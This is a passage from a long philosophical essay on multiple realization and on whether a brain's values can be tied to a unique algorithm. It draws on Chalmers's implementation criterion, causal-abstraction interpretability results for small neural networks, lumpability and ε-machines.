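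Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set a more demanding standard. Two realizations must do the same job but differ in a way that matters to how they do it, which Polger and Shapiro call being "differently the same". Two corkscrews of different colours don't qualify, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. Nor do a steel one and an aluminium one, if both metals are strong enough. Recovery after injury and the rewired ferrets don't meet the standard because the function itself changed. Shapiro argues that if two realizers have the same properties relevant to the function, they are one realizer. If those properties differ, the two probably do different things, and whatever they still share will be as uninformative as the law that all mousetraps catch mice.

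Ken Aizawa answers the dilemma with *compensating differences*. Suppose one neuron receives an input of 10 units and fires at a threshold of 8, while another receives 15 and fires at 13. Both inputs exceed the threshold by 2 units. The neurons differ in exactly the properties that determine whether they fire, but the differences cancel, so the result is the same rather than merely similar. The lobster circuits, whose varied synapses and ion channels produced nearly identical rhythms, are plausible larger-scale examples. Mazviita Chirimuuta adds that biologists routinely study how living systems keep working while their parts change, and that a definition that excludes most of these cases may miss something about life.

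Polger and Shapiro (2023) also argue, in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, that a brain's states need not be multiply realizable just because the brain computes. They say that people who infer this from the fact that the same program can run on many machines confuse two meanings of "abstract". A Turing machine is abstract because it is a mathematical object, not a physical one, whereas a description of a brain is abstract because it leaves out detail. Someone who calculates how fast a ball rolls down a slope also leaves out detail, but nobody infers from this that rolling is multiply realized. Likewise, mapping both p1 and p2 to "favours tea" in the toy agent ignores the difference between them, but leaves open whether that difference is like the colour of a corkscrew or like a different way of pulling the cork.

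In *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?*, Maimon and Hemmo (2020) use case studies of recovery and learning to argue that the brain's changes come from mechanisms already present in its neural or biochemical structure, and that this strengthens the identity theory. Kim and Bickle similarly argue that recovery after damage follows a regular course through mechanisms that many species share. But an orderly mechanism can explain how a function moved from one set of neurons to another without making the two sets alike. And if the substitute neurons were in place all along, the brain already had two realizers before the injury, which adds to the case for multiple realization.

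In the usual thought experiment, someone replaces a person's neurons with chips that have the same inputs and outputs, and the person carries on as before. Rosa Cao objects in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) that neurons do much more than pass on electrical signals. They respond to chemicals such as nitric oxide that spread outside synapses, and they change themselves with use. They also interact with astrocytes, which are cells that regulate synapses. Cao counts a unit's changes to its own state as part of its output, because they affect how it responds later. A replacement would have to match all of this, and very few physical things could.

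This is a strong argument against silicon brains, but it has less force within a single brain, because a second pathway made of neurons and astrocytes already has the right chemistry. Cao also limits her claim to a brain's functions taken as a whole. She is agnostic, or even optimistic, about multiple realization of narrow capacities in restricted conditions, and choosing between two drinks might be one such capacity. Chirimuuta, whom Cao quotes, thinks that living material can be crucial to a function that still has many realizers, as a tornado keeps its shape while the air in it changes. Cao accepts that descriptions at that level would be desirable but doubts that they will be available.

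### What each verdict does to the mapping

A mapping can meet the exact criterion whether or not the physical states that realize a formal state belong to philosophically distinct kinds. Whether they do still matters, because the answer determines which groups of physical states to try.

If Figdor is right about a case, the mapping assigns a disjunction of realizers to one formal state. Suppose the toy agent has a backup pathway with states r1 and r2, which take over from p1 and p2 when the main pathway fails. The formal state "favours tea" then covers p1, p2, r1 and r2. The mapping is exact if, whatever the input, r1 and r2 also lead to tea and then to another of these four states. A backup that worked only for familiar drinks would not meet this condition. Even a disjunction that does can lengthen the description, which counts against it under Ku's compression criterion.

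If Polger and Shapiro or Cao are right, the two pathways probably carry out different functions, and the brain runs a mixture of algorithms. A mixture can still be described as one algorithm when something in the brain determines which algorithm is in use. The mice have four rules for choosing, but a single larger automaton can contain all four if it has a variable for which rule is in use. That variable needs its own rules, which may take recent rewards and choices as inputs. Whether the larger automaton satisfies an exact criterion depends on whether the switches follow those inputs without exception, and in the model the switches are only probable. If thirst drives some of the switches, the automaton also needs a variable for how much the mouse wants water, which belongs with the mouse's preferences.

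Maimon and Hemmo's account suggests that the mapping changes with time and that a known mechanism controls the change. For example, drift might lead the agent's brain to swap two firing patterns, A and B, between March and June as its wiring changes from W1 to W2.

| Firing pattern | Wiring | Choice | Mapping from the pattern alone, made in March | Mapping from pattern and wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
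| A | W1 (March) | tea | favours tea | favours tea |
| B | W1 (March) | coffee | favours coffee | favours coffee |
| A | W2 (June) | coffee | favours tea (wrong) | favours coffee |
| B | W2 (June) | tea | favours coffee (wrong) | favours tea |

Real drift is more gradual and messier than a swap, but the remedy is the same. A mapping based only on firing has to change between March and June, while one that also uses the wiring can stay fixed. Ku's complete causal model would include the wiring, but an attribution based on recordings of neural activity would go out of date.

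The mapping may change only when something physical changes. If people could change it each day to fit that day's results, a coin that landed heads on Monday and tails on Tuesday would count as favouring tea both days, with heads meaning tea on Monday and tails meaning tea on Tuesday. Tying the mapping to the wiring prevents this, because the observer must then specify, before the agent chooses, what A and B would lead to under either wiring.

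Horgan's case of a single moment is harder, because two pathways can be active together and there may be no switch between them. Suppose the toy agent has two pathways that can each favour tea or coffee, and that they always agree in ordinary life. A mapping that reads only the first pathway then fits the agent's choices just as well as one that reads only the second. But the exact criterion also covers states the brain never enters, including those in which the pathways disagree. If the first pathway would always win, the mapping that reads only the second fails, and if the winner would vary at random, both mappings fail. Nobody could find out which of these is true by watching the intact brain. An experimenter would have to make one pathway disagree with the other and see which drink the agent took.

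## Without noise, would a complete record of a brain pick out one algorithm?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine scientists who can record a brain's activity in as much detail as they like and change any part of it with perfect precision. Suppose this brain also has no noise, so the same state and input always lead to the same result. Slips would then no longer cause the exact criterion to fail, but the scientists might still find more than one algorithm that met it.

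Multiple realization would not stop researchers with a complete record of a brain from finding at least one algorithm that fits it, because Chalmers's definition lets a group of quite different physical states stand for one formal state. The difficulty is deciding which groups to allow. If any group is allowed, the mapping can cover every realizer, but a great many algorithms will also fit the same brain. If only "natural" groups are allowed, such as states of a single brain area, the mapping may have to leave some realizers out. For example, if the toy agent's main pathway failed, the agent would enter the backup state r1. The narrower "favours tea" state would not include r1, so the rule "an agent that favours tea still favours it afterwards" would fail. One could give the backup pathway its own formal state, but an algorithm with a new state for every realizer would soon be little more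 than a record of the brain's physical states.

### Putnam's rock

Putnam's argument shows how much the first option allows. He considered a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton with no inputs that alternates between two states, A and B. Chalmers reconstructs the argument in four steps.

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it slightly.
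2. Call the set of states that the rock passes through in the first minute s1, in the second minute s2, and so on up to s7. Since no state recurs, these sets do not overlap.
3. Group s1, s3, s5 and s7 together as a, and s2, s4 and s6 together as b.
4. Map a to A and b to B. The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which is what the automaton does.

The same recipe works for any other automaton without inputs, with a different assignment of minutes to states.

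Chalmers allows the odd groups but objects that the recipe covers only what the rock did, not what it would have done. A jolt at 12:03 might have put the rock in a state that belongs to neither group. The recipe also assigns nothing to any further states of the automaton that the rock never reaches.

He then shows that two small additions answer both objections: a *clock*, which passes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, which stays in whatever position somebody sets. For an automaton with four states and the rules A → B, B → A, C → D and D → A, the mapping can then assign a formal state to every combination of clock state and dial position.

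| Dial position | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | B |
| 2 | C | D | A | B |

The first row starts with A, and the rules determine the rest of it. That row never reaches C, so the second row starts with C. An automaton with more unreached states would need more rows. The physical counterpart of each state is the set of all combinations marked with that state.

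Every rule now holds for every combination, including those the system never enters, because the clock always advances and the dial stays where it was set. If somebody had set the dial to 2 at the start, the system would have gone from C to D. The clock has to run forever, or the last column would have no successor. Chalmers thinks that most physical systems contain a dial, since marks on a rock would do, and probably a clock too. So almost anything runs every automaton that takes no inputs, even if the rules have to cover situations that never arise.

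Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, because their sequence of states is fixed, whereas a person's next state depends on what happens to them. Inputs make it harder to assign many automata to one system, but not impossible. As with the machine that always prints zero, a system with a dial and a record of all its inputs runs every automaton that matches its input-output behaviour.

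This would defeat any attempt to read off values. Suppose the only inputs are offers of the two labelled cups that Ana and Ben chose between. A system with a dial and a full memory of its inputs would run both Ana's algorithm and Ben's, so examining its insides would not help decide which of their opposite tastes it has.

Choosing the smallest automaton doesn't solve this. Chalmers cites a standard theorem that any two automata with the same input-output behaviour both implement some simpler automaton with that behaviour. In this example, the simplest one takes the cup labelled "tea" and has no beliefs or tastes.

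### What structured states exclude

Chalmers blocks the memory trick by requiring automata whose states have several components, each in its own region of the physical system. Suppose an automaton has three components, and each region records only its own past and the latest input. The first region's next state then depends only on that region's current state and the input, while the first component's next value will usually depend on the other two components as well. Some combinations of states will therefore lead to the wrong result.

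The trick works only if every region records the past of all the regions. With three components, each record triples in length at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. For an automaton complex enough to describe a mind, the system would outgrow the known universe within a fraction of a second of brain activity. Such systems are logically possible, and Chalmers would like to exclude them too, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each rule, but he leaves the details open.

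His requirement ties each component to one region, so it may also exclude an algorithm that the brain runs. A computer with virtual memory stores a variable's value wherever there is free space, so no fixed region holds it. Brains may do something similar, since representational drift changes which neurons are active in a familiar task.

Chalmers can't simply drop the rule. Without it, a "component" could be any grouping of the states of the whole system, and an automaton with structured states would be as easy to implement as one without. He suggests replacing the rule with a weaker condition of independence between components, which he doesn't specify. Alternatively, he suggests that the system implements a more complex automaton, which keeps track of where each value is and has a purely mathematical relation to the original one.

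The requirement therefore answers the claim that a rock runs everything. It was never meant to show that a brain runs only one thing.

### Small networks with thousands of explanations

Artificial neural networks are the best place to look for an answer, because researchers can record and change every part of them. The researchers' version of the exact criterion is *causal abstraction*. It represents both the system and the algorithm as causal models and requires a mapping between them that preserves the effects of interventions. If you change something in the system and then translate the result, you must get the same answer as if you translate first and then make the corresponding change in the algorithm. This is Ku's requirement that two routes agree, with interventions added.

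In practice, researchers swap activity from one run of a network into another. Suppose a network looks at two pairs of cups and answers "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One hypothesis is that part of its activity stands for "the first pair matches". To test this, an experimenter shows the network two matching pairs, so the right answer is "yes". Before the network answers, the experimenter replaces that part of its activity with activity recorded when the first pair didn't match. If the hypothesis is correct, the answer should change to "no". The share of swaps that turn out as the algorithm predicts is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, and the exact criterion requires 100%.

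Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute the XOR of two inputs, then applied strict tests to it. The network had two layers of three neurons between its inputs and its output, which was small enough for them to list every part that might compute XOR.

They first ran every sub-network, or *circuit*, on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. Next, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's variables under swaps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways of fitting them. The first search excluded interpretations that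 differed only by swapping 0 and 1, so relabelling does not explain most of this variety.

They repeated both searches on many networks of different sizes, each trained on a single logic gate.

| Search | Median number of explanations with 2 neurons per layer | Median with 5 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithms first | 8 | 3,700 |

None of the networks had exactly one interpretation in the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping in the second. These figures are probably too low because Méloux and colleagues had to skip the larger circuits.

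Some of these explanations differ less than one might expect from their number. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Two of them agree about every neuron except the last, which computes "not X" in one and "Y and not X" in the other, where X and Y are the two neurons that feed it. These gates differ only when X and Y are both 0, and if the rest of the interpretation is right, no input to the network produces that state. An experimenter who forced both neurons to 0 could rule out at least one of the two interpretations. Chalmers's criterion covers states that a system never enters, so applying it would require this kind of test and might rule out many of the 45,543 explanations.

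The results of the second search are harder to dismiss because that search already uses interventions. Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain complexity on the same network, and four had perfect mappings, so the test ruled out most formulas but did not single one out.

### Any algorithm in any network

The number of algorithms that fit also depends on how complex the mapping may be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied mappings that reversibly re-code the activity in each layer of a network, then read each of the algorithm's variables from a separate part of the result. They proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network perfectly if the re-coding can be arbitrarily complex.

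1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. For every layer and every possible output, there is some pattern of activity in that layer that leads to that output.
4. The algorithm's variables can be matched to parts of the network in the right order, which usually requires only that the network is large enough.
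5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why the theorem holds. If a layer's activity identifies the input exactly, a sufficiently complicated re-coding can work out the value of each of the algorithm's variables for that input. If every output is reachable from every layer, the re-coding can also turn each swap into activity that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. Most of the computation then happens in the re-coding.

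The theorem covers only swaps whose values could arise from some input, or from other such swaps. Chalmers asks for more, but researchers typically test with swaps of this kind.

Sutter and colleagues also tested how this works in practice, using a network trained on the task with two pairs and three candidate algorithms.

| What the mapping may do | How well the algorithms fitted the trained network |
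|---|---|
| Assign each variable its own set of neurons | Generally worst |
| Rotate each layer's activity first, so that a variable can be spread over many neurons | Much worse in the third layer than earlier, for two of the algorithms |
| Re-code each layer with a separate neural network | Almost perfectly in every layer, for the same two algorithms |

The third algorithm, which only copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step, scored about 50% with every type of mapping. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their re-coding network was too small for it. So a perfect mapping can exist even if no one can find it.

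Their most striking results came from untrained networks. With the most complex mappings, the algorithm for the two-pair task reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random connections. They then tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". An algorithm for this task fitted models of every size almost perfectly before any training. These models couldn't do the task, so they did not even meet the fifth assumption, and presumably the mapping had learned the task instead.

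An obvious response is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. In the largest of these models, the fit under simple mappings rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance on the task, as one would expect if the mappings captured something real. Sutter and colleagues lean towards this view but say they cannot justify it formally. This restriction also risks leaving out real encodings. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store sequences of symbols in a way that no rotation can separate, because the strength of the activity encodes each symbol's position. They describe a similar dispute in neuroscience, where researchers commonly use linear mappings to relate brain activity to models, and critics have called these mappings both too permissive and too restrictive.

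The dilemma therefore applies to real networks. With mappings from single neurons, researchers may find no algorithm in a network even when it performs its task well, but with unlimited mappings they can find one in a network that does nothing useful. Preferring short algorithms wouldn't exclude such mappings unless the length of the mapping also counted.

### Can an attribution be true but unhelpful?

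Geiger and colleagues accept that a network can implement an algorithm under a very complicated mapping. They think people who feel that such a network doesn't really implement the algorithm are reacting to a bad explanation.

They illustrate this with two machines for the task with two pairs. The first works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. The second works out whether the first pair matches, then computes the final answer directly from all four items, without separately working out whether the second pair matches. But its two stored values determine whether the second pair matches. If the first pair matches and the final answer is "yes", for example, the second pair must match too, and the other combinations work the same way. Under this re-coding, the second machine implements the first machine's algorithm.

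The mapping even lets an experimenter control the second machine as if it were the first, though awkwardly. To make it act as if the first pair didn't match, the experimenter must change the stored value for the first pair and also rebuild the part that computes the final answer, so that the answer depends only on the second pair.

Geiger and colleagues doubt that we could ask for more than this if we wanted to explain only how one machine handles a fixed set of inputs. Usually, though, we want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more learning. Suppose a child does the task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child uses the first machine's algorithm, we should expect the same method to work with a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows. This prediction is reliable only if the parts of the brain that stand for "the second pair matches"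 respond to arrows as they do to faces. A mapping that has little to do with how the brain works gives us no reason to expect that they will.

Sutter and colleagues found that a complex mapping fitted to sentences with one set of names scored poorly on sentences with different names.

Generalization is an attractive test for a theory of values, because a person's values matter most in situations they haven't yet faced. It is especially relevant to Ku's construction, which simulates the ways an agent could continue from its present state. A mapping that broke down as soon as the agent learned something would be useless for this simulation.

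But the test is weaker for Ku than in a laboratory. Researchers need an algorithm that generalizes because they have seen only a few of a system's responses. Ku assumes a complete causal model and unlimited computing power, so she could predict every response without any algorithm. She could require the mapping to hold for every possible input, but by Sutter and colleagues' theorem such a mapping exists as long as the assumptions hold. Geiger and colleagues also hold that a good explanation depends on the goals and background knowledge of the people seeking it, but it would be odd if what Ana values depended on what her observers wanted to predict.

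The exact criterion also makes it hard to say that a system has made a mistake. Geiger and colleagues describe a noiseless network that follows the two-pair algorithm, except that it always treats one pair of different items as the same. Under the exact criterion, the network implements an algorithm that includes this exception. To call the exception an error, we have to prefer a less accurate description, perhaps because it is simpler or because the larger system tends to correct the mistake. For example, if the toy agent always took coffee when the tea was in a red cup, an exact algorithm could include a dislike of red cups, even if the cause was a quirk of its vision.

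### Are objective attributions enough?

Chalmers expects a brain to run a large number of algorithms, and which one we find depends on which part of the brain we look at and in how much detail. An observer can choose which description to use, but that doesn't affect which ones are true. The philosopher John Searle claimed that his wall runs a word processor under the right interpretation. Chalmers replies that the wall almost certainly lacks the causal organization to do so.

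Physicists can work with more than one true description of the same system. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in terms of different things but make identical predictions. Engineers can launch a satellite without deciding which is correct. Similarly, engineers who only want to predict and control a network may not care which of its 45,543 interpretations they use.

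Objective facts about which algorithms Ana's brain runs may not be enough for someone who wants to do what she values. "Ana's brain runs an algorithm that ranks tea above coffee" and "Ana's brain runs an algorithm that ranks coffee above tea" could both be objectively true, just as one electrical component can be both an AND gate and an OR gate, but they would lead to different choices about what to bring her. Such facts are enough only if all the algorithms that fit her brain give her the same preferences, as the two-state, three-state and four-state algorithms did for the toy agent.

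One possibility is that Ana has several sets of values. Chalmers suggests that if a computer ran two complex AI programs at once, we should expect two minds, so mental properties might belong to a system together with an automaton, not to the system alone. But his two programs are independent, and two interpretations of a single process are much less like two people. It also isn't obvious how much each interpretation's preferences should count. Ku has a rule for combining the utility functions of an agent's possible continuations, but if we applied it to rival descriptions, the result would depend on how many descriptions there were. In Méloux and colleagues' networks, that number grew enormously when each layer had three more neurons.

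### From small networks to brains

These results may not apply to brains, because the networks in Méloux and colleagues' main experiments were tiny and most learned only one task. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as gates were added, up to about four gates. Beyond that, the changes were not statistically significant. A brain does far more than four things with the same neurons, so it may be more constrained than these networks.

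Size could have the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that the problem might disappear in much larger systems but argue that anyone who thinks so needs to show why.

The theorem that any algorithm fits any network may not apply to brains. It covers algorithms without loops, but brains are full of feedback, though researchers can sometimes treat a loop as a chain of steps in time. It also assumes that no layer loses information about the input, but a brain probably discards much of what reaches the senses. However, the complex mappings also worked well on some networks that did not meet the theorem's assumptions.

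The algorithms in these experiments are also unlike a decision algorithm, because XOR formulas contain no beliefs or preferences and two formulas that fit the same network always give the same output. The results make it likely that more than one algorithm would fit a noiseless brain unless something limited the mapping, but they provide no evidence about how often those algorithms would differ on what the person wants.

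## Can a probabilistic criterion restore a single algorithm?

A noisy brain fails the exact criterion because each rule allows only one outcome. The natural fix is to put probabilities into the rules. Chalmers thinks "simple changes" to his definition would do this, and Egan (2012), in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, calls them "minor tweaking". Neither specifies the changes, but they are easy to work out from the original definition.

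A rule of an ordinary automaton has the form (S, I) → (S′, O′). A *probabilistic automaton* M instead gives, for each state S and input I, a probability for every possible pair of next state and output. Call this probability M(S′, O′ | S, I). A physical system P implements M when some mapping f satisfies the following condition for every S, I, S′ and O′:

If P is in any state s with f(s) = S and receives any input i with f(i) = I, the total probability that it enters some state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and produces some output o′ with f(o′) = O′ is exactly M(S′, O′ | S, I).

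This is the *probabilistic criterion*. "Total" means that it doesn't matter which physical state the system enters, as long as that state stands for S′. "Any" means that every physical state must have the right probability by itself. If p1 always led to tea and p2 led to tea 80% of the time, the average would be 90%, but the pair would not implement a rule that leads to tea with probability 0.9.

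The toy agent whose four states each lead to the matching drink with probability 0.9 failed every line of the exact check, but it passes this one. Its rules are "an agent that favours tea takes tea with probability 0.9 and still favours tea" and the equivalent for coffee. The states keep their ordinary meaning, and the check doesn't require us to list the agent's future slips or treat noise as a hidden input.

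The repair works only if the brain's physical states give choices probabilities other than 0 and 1. If the position of every molecule in the brain determined the choice, a mapping from those states would have to meet the exact criterion again. To get a probability like 0.9, one would then have to describe the brain more coarsely, for example by the activity of its neurons, and let the probabilities account for the finer details. That probability would reflect how often the finer conditions occur as well as how the neurons work. Ku's causal model is complete, so the repair helps her only if some of the brain's randomness is irreducible or if she describes the brain only at a level such as neurons.

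### When can two physical states count as one?

In the 1960s, the mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell answered a version of this question for Markov chains. A Markov chain moves randomly between states, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Merging some of its states usually destroys this property, as *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) points out, because the merged state leaves out information that affects what happens next. A chain is *lumpable* under a grouping if merging the grouped states preserves the property.

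*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) restates Kemeny and Snell's condition: a Markov chain is lumpable if and only if all states in the same group have the same total probability of moving into each group, including their own. Kemeny and Snell's chains produce no outputs, so for an agent the condition has to cover the probability of each combination of choice and next group. It then amounts to the probabilistic criterion.

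| Chance of tea from p1 | Chance of tea from p2 | Next state | Do p1 and p2 merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | Each leads to the other | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | Each leads to the other | No, because the chances of tea differ |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | p1 leads to p2, but p2 leads to p1 only 95% of the time and otherwise to q1 | No, because only p2 can lead to a change of taste |

In the middle case, the criterion rules out merging the two states and giving the group their average probability of tea, 0.88. The agent alternates between p1 and p2, so its real chance of tea alternates between 0.90 and 0.86. The probability of tea on two offers in a row is 0.774, and the merged rule predicts 0.7744. Someone comparing odd-numbered offers with even-numbered ones would need about 1,000 of each for an 80% chance of noticing the difference. The criterion would apply even if nobody could measure the difference,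 because it concerns the probabilities themselves.

Some mergers of states work only if the agent starts in certain states. Suppose that p1 and p2 each led back to itself, with chances of tea of 0.90 and 0.86. An agent that started in p1 would behave as if the group had a single probability of 0.90, but one that might have started in either state would not. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) explains that Kemeny and Snell's condition makes the merged process a Markov chain for every starting distribution. Chalmers similarly requires a mapping to cover states that the system never visits.

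When the condition holds, the merged states form what Atay and colleagues call a *level*, with its own laws, and the grouping passes Ku's two-route test. They add that merging can make a system look more or less random. Leaving out detail can make it look more random, and averaging over many noisy parts can make it look less random.

### Three kinds of machine that are unique

Lumpability is a test for a given grouping of states, and many groupings may pass it. The toy agent passes when its four states are sorted into two groups, and also when each state is its own group. Mathematicians have three ways to pick a single grouping, and each depends on something that has to be fixed beforehand.

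The oldest of these results applies to deterministic automata. An automaton's behaviour consists of the outputs it gives, from a fixed starting state, to every sequence of inputs. Two input sequences are equivalent if any further inputs produce the same outputs after both. Any automaton with a given behaviour must reach different states after two sequences that are not equivalent, or it would give the wrong output to some later input. The smallest such automaton has exactly one state for each class of equivalent sequences, so it is unique up to relabelling its states.

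The result depends on which inputs are possible. An agent that starts in p1, never slips and receives only offers of tea or coffee always takes tea, so its smallest automaton has one state. If the inputs include a bad cup of tea, after which the agent favours coffee, the smallest automaton has two states.

Computer scientists use *probabilistic bisimulation* to group the states of systems with noise. They first choose labels, which are features that all states in a group must share, such as the chance of each drink, and group the states by label. They then split any group whose members have different probabilities of moving into some group, and repeat this until no group needs splitting. For the agent in the last row of the table, the first step puts p1 and p2 together, because both have a 0.90 chance of tea. The next step separates them, because only p2 can lead to the group that favours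 coffee.

This procedure finds the coarsest valid grouping, and there can be only one. Suppose two groupings both pass the test, and we merge any groups that overlap. Each merged group is then made up of whole groups from either original, so states that shared a group in one of the originals have equal chances of entering any merged group. The merged grouping therefore passes too, and it is at least as coarse as both originals. But the coarsest grouping is unique only for the chosen labels. If the only label were "takes a drink", all four states would stay together, and the agent would again have its one-state algorithm.

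Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, start from observations instead of physical states. They consider a process that produces a sequence of symbols, such as a record of drinks. They treat two histories as equivalent if both give the same probabilities for everything that could follow, and call each class of equivalent histories a *causal state*. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form an *ε-machine*. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes it as a deterministic finite-state machine with probabilities added. Deterministic here means that the current state and the next symbol together fix the next state.

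Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no grouping of histories predicts better than the causal states, and any grouping that predicts equally well needs at least as much memory. They measure memory by the uncertainty about the current state, so a machine with one state needs 0 bits and a machine with two equally likely states needs 1 bit. A grouping that mixes histories from two causal states in one state blurs two different sets of predictions, so it predicts worse. A grouping that predicts equally well can therefore only subdivide causal states, which never reduces the memory it needs. If it needs the same memory, it must be the same grouping, apart from histories that have zero probability.

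That exception doesn't matter for prediction, but a mapping from brain states has to cover situations that never arise. Shalizi and Crutchfield's proofs also assume that the observer knows the exact probabilities of sequences of every length, and that these probabilities don't change over time. People learn and age, so the probabilities of their choices do change. Shalizi and Crutchfield say they could extend most of their results to changing processes, but that it is unclear how much content the extensions would have. They also use "causal" in a weak sense, to mean that one kind of event regularly follows another. A causal state is a set of past observations and need not correspond to anything inside the system that produced them.

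### A brain need not run the smallest machine

Shalizi and Crutchfield mention that one could easily add internal states to a machine without changing the process an observer sees. Such extra states are common in biology. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* (2017) notes that some physical systems have "vast internal mechanistic redundancy", while others use only the minimum resources. A brain with a backup pathway for choosing drinks has more states than its behaviour requires, and the extra states are useful after an injury.

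If the automaton is deterministic, a brain with this extra structure still implements the smallest machine, along with a more detailed one. The theorem singles out only the smallest, but the details that machine leaves out may be the ones that matter, as with the opposite tastes of Ana and Ben.

An ε-machine describes what an ideal observer should expect of an agent, and it can fail to describe a noisy agent's internal states at all. Suppose an agent has two internal states, favouring tea and favouring coffee. It chooses its favourite nine times in ten and has a 1% chance of switching favourites after each choice. An observer who starts with no idea which drink it favours should be 89% confident that it favours tea after seeing one tea, 97.7% after two in a row, and 98.7% after three, but only 48% after a tea and then a coffee. Each of these levels of confidence gives different predictions,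 so each belongs to a different causal state. Longer runs of tea keep adding new causal states, so the ε-machine has infinitely many, and an agent with two states cannot implement it.

This typically happens when the sequence of observations doesn't reveal the generating machine's state. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) reports that such processes usually have uncountably many causal states. The uniqueness theorem avoids the problem by considering only machines whose state an observer can work out from the past. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) states that a process can have many machines that produce it but only one ε-machine.

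A brain has to make choices, not forecast them, so one could look for the smallest machine that produces the right sequences instead of the smallest one that lets an observer predict them. In *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017) did this for sequences of two symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. They found that the smallest producer often needs less memory than the ε-machine and need not be unique.

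One case is equivalent to an agent that likes variety and, when choosing between coffee and tea, switches from its last drink three times in four. The ε-machine stores the last drink, which takes 1 bit. Two other machines produce exactly the same sequences with about 0.92 bits. In one of them, the agent has one state where it always takes coffee and another where it takes tea three times in four. After coffee it always goes to the second state, and after tea it goes to the coffee-only state two times in three. The other machine is the mirror image, with a tea-only state.

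These two machines are equally small, but they differ in more than the names of their states, since one has a state in which the agent would refuse tea and the other has a state in which it would refuse coffee. *Software in the natural world* (2024) describes the ε-machine as the simplest computational mechanism that could give rise to a system's dynamics. If simplicity is measured by memory, this is true only if an observer must be able to tell the machine's state from its past, and nothing requires that of a brain.

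### Three readings of a 90% choice

Suppose Ana accepts tea nine times out of ten, and her earlier choices make no difference. At least three rules would produce this pattern.

| Reading | What happens on each offer | Chance of tea |
|---|---|---|
| "Always take tea", on faulty hardware | The rule selects tea, but one time in ten a fault leads to coffee | 0.9 |
| "Take tea with probability 0.9", run perfectly | One random step selects tea nine times in ten | 0.9 |
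| "Toss a fair coin one time in five, otherwise take tea", run perfectly | Tea on the 80% of offers without a toss and on half of the rest | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 |

A longer record of Ana's choices would not help, because each possible sequence of drinks has the same probability under all three rules. Her ε-machine has a single state, since her past choices don't change the probabilities for her next one. *Strong and Weak Optimizations in Classical and Quantum Models of Stochastic Processes* (2018) gives the example of a biased coin, which has a one-state ε-machine but also larger models that predict it equally well.

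"Take tea with probability 0.9" satisfies the probabilistic criterion under all three readings, because it only states the probabilities. "Always take tea" never satisfies it, because it gives coffee a probability of zero. The rule with the coin satisfies it only if Ana's brain has the additional states that the rule describes, such as one for being about to toss. The criterion therefore does pick out an algorithm that is true of Ana under every reading, but only by counting any faults as part of the algorithm.

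Philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) considers a computer that malfunctions while calculating a function. On a causal account like Chalmers's, the computer has calculated a different function. On a *mechanistic* account, which defines computation by what a system's parts are for, it has failed to calculate the right one. On a mechanistic account, then, Ana's brain could be running "always take tea" and sometimes failing. To show this, we would need to establish what the relevant parts of her brain are for, which presumably depends on evolution and learning.

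Evolution can also favour randomness. Ruebeck and colleagues introduce their work with a mouse that survives by taking a path that a fox can't predict. The fox might not be able to tell a mechanism for turning at random from a fault that made the mouse turn the wrong way. The Bactra Review's discussion of Daniel Dennett's *Brainchildren* points out that algorithms may legitimately call on noise "of specified sorts". So whether a brain's noise is a fault or part of its method depends on the brain.

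The clearest evidence would be a separable source of randomness that the rest of the brain uses. If Ana's brain runs the rule with the coin, the activity of some part should vary at random, and other circuits should respond to it when they select a drink. Holding that part in one state would remove the randomness without disturbing anything else. If her brain runs "always take tea" on faulty hardware, no such part should exist. The slips should come from many small failures between selection and movement, and more reliable synapses should push her rate of tea towards 100%.

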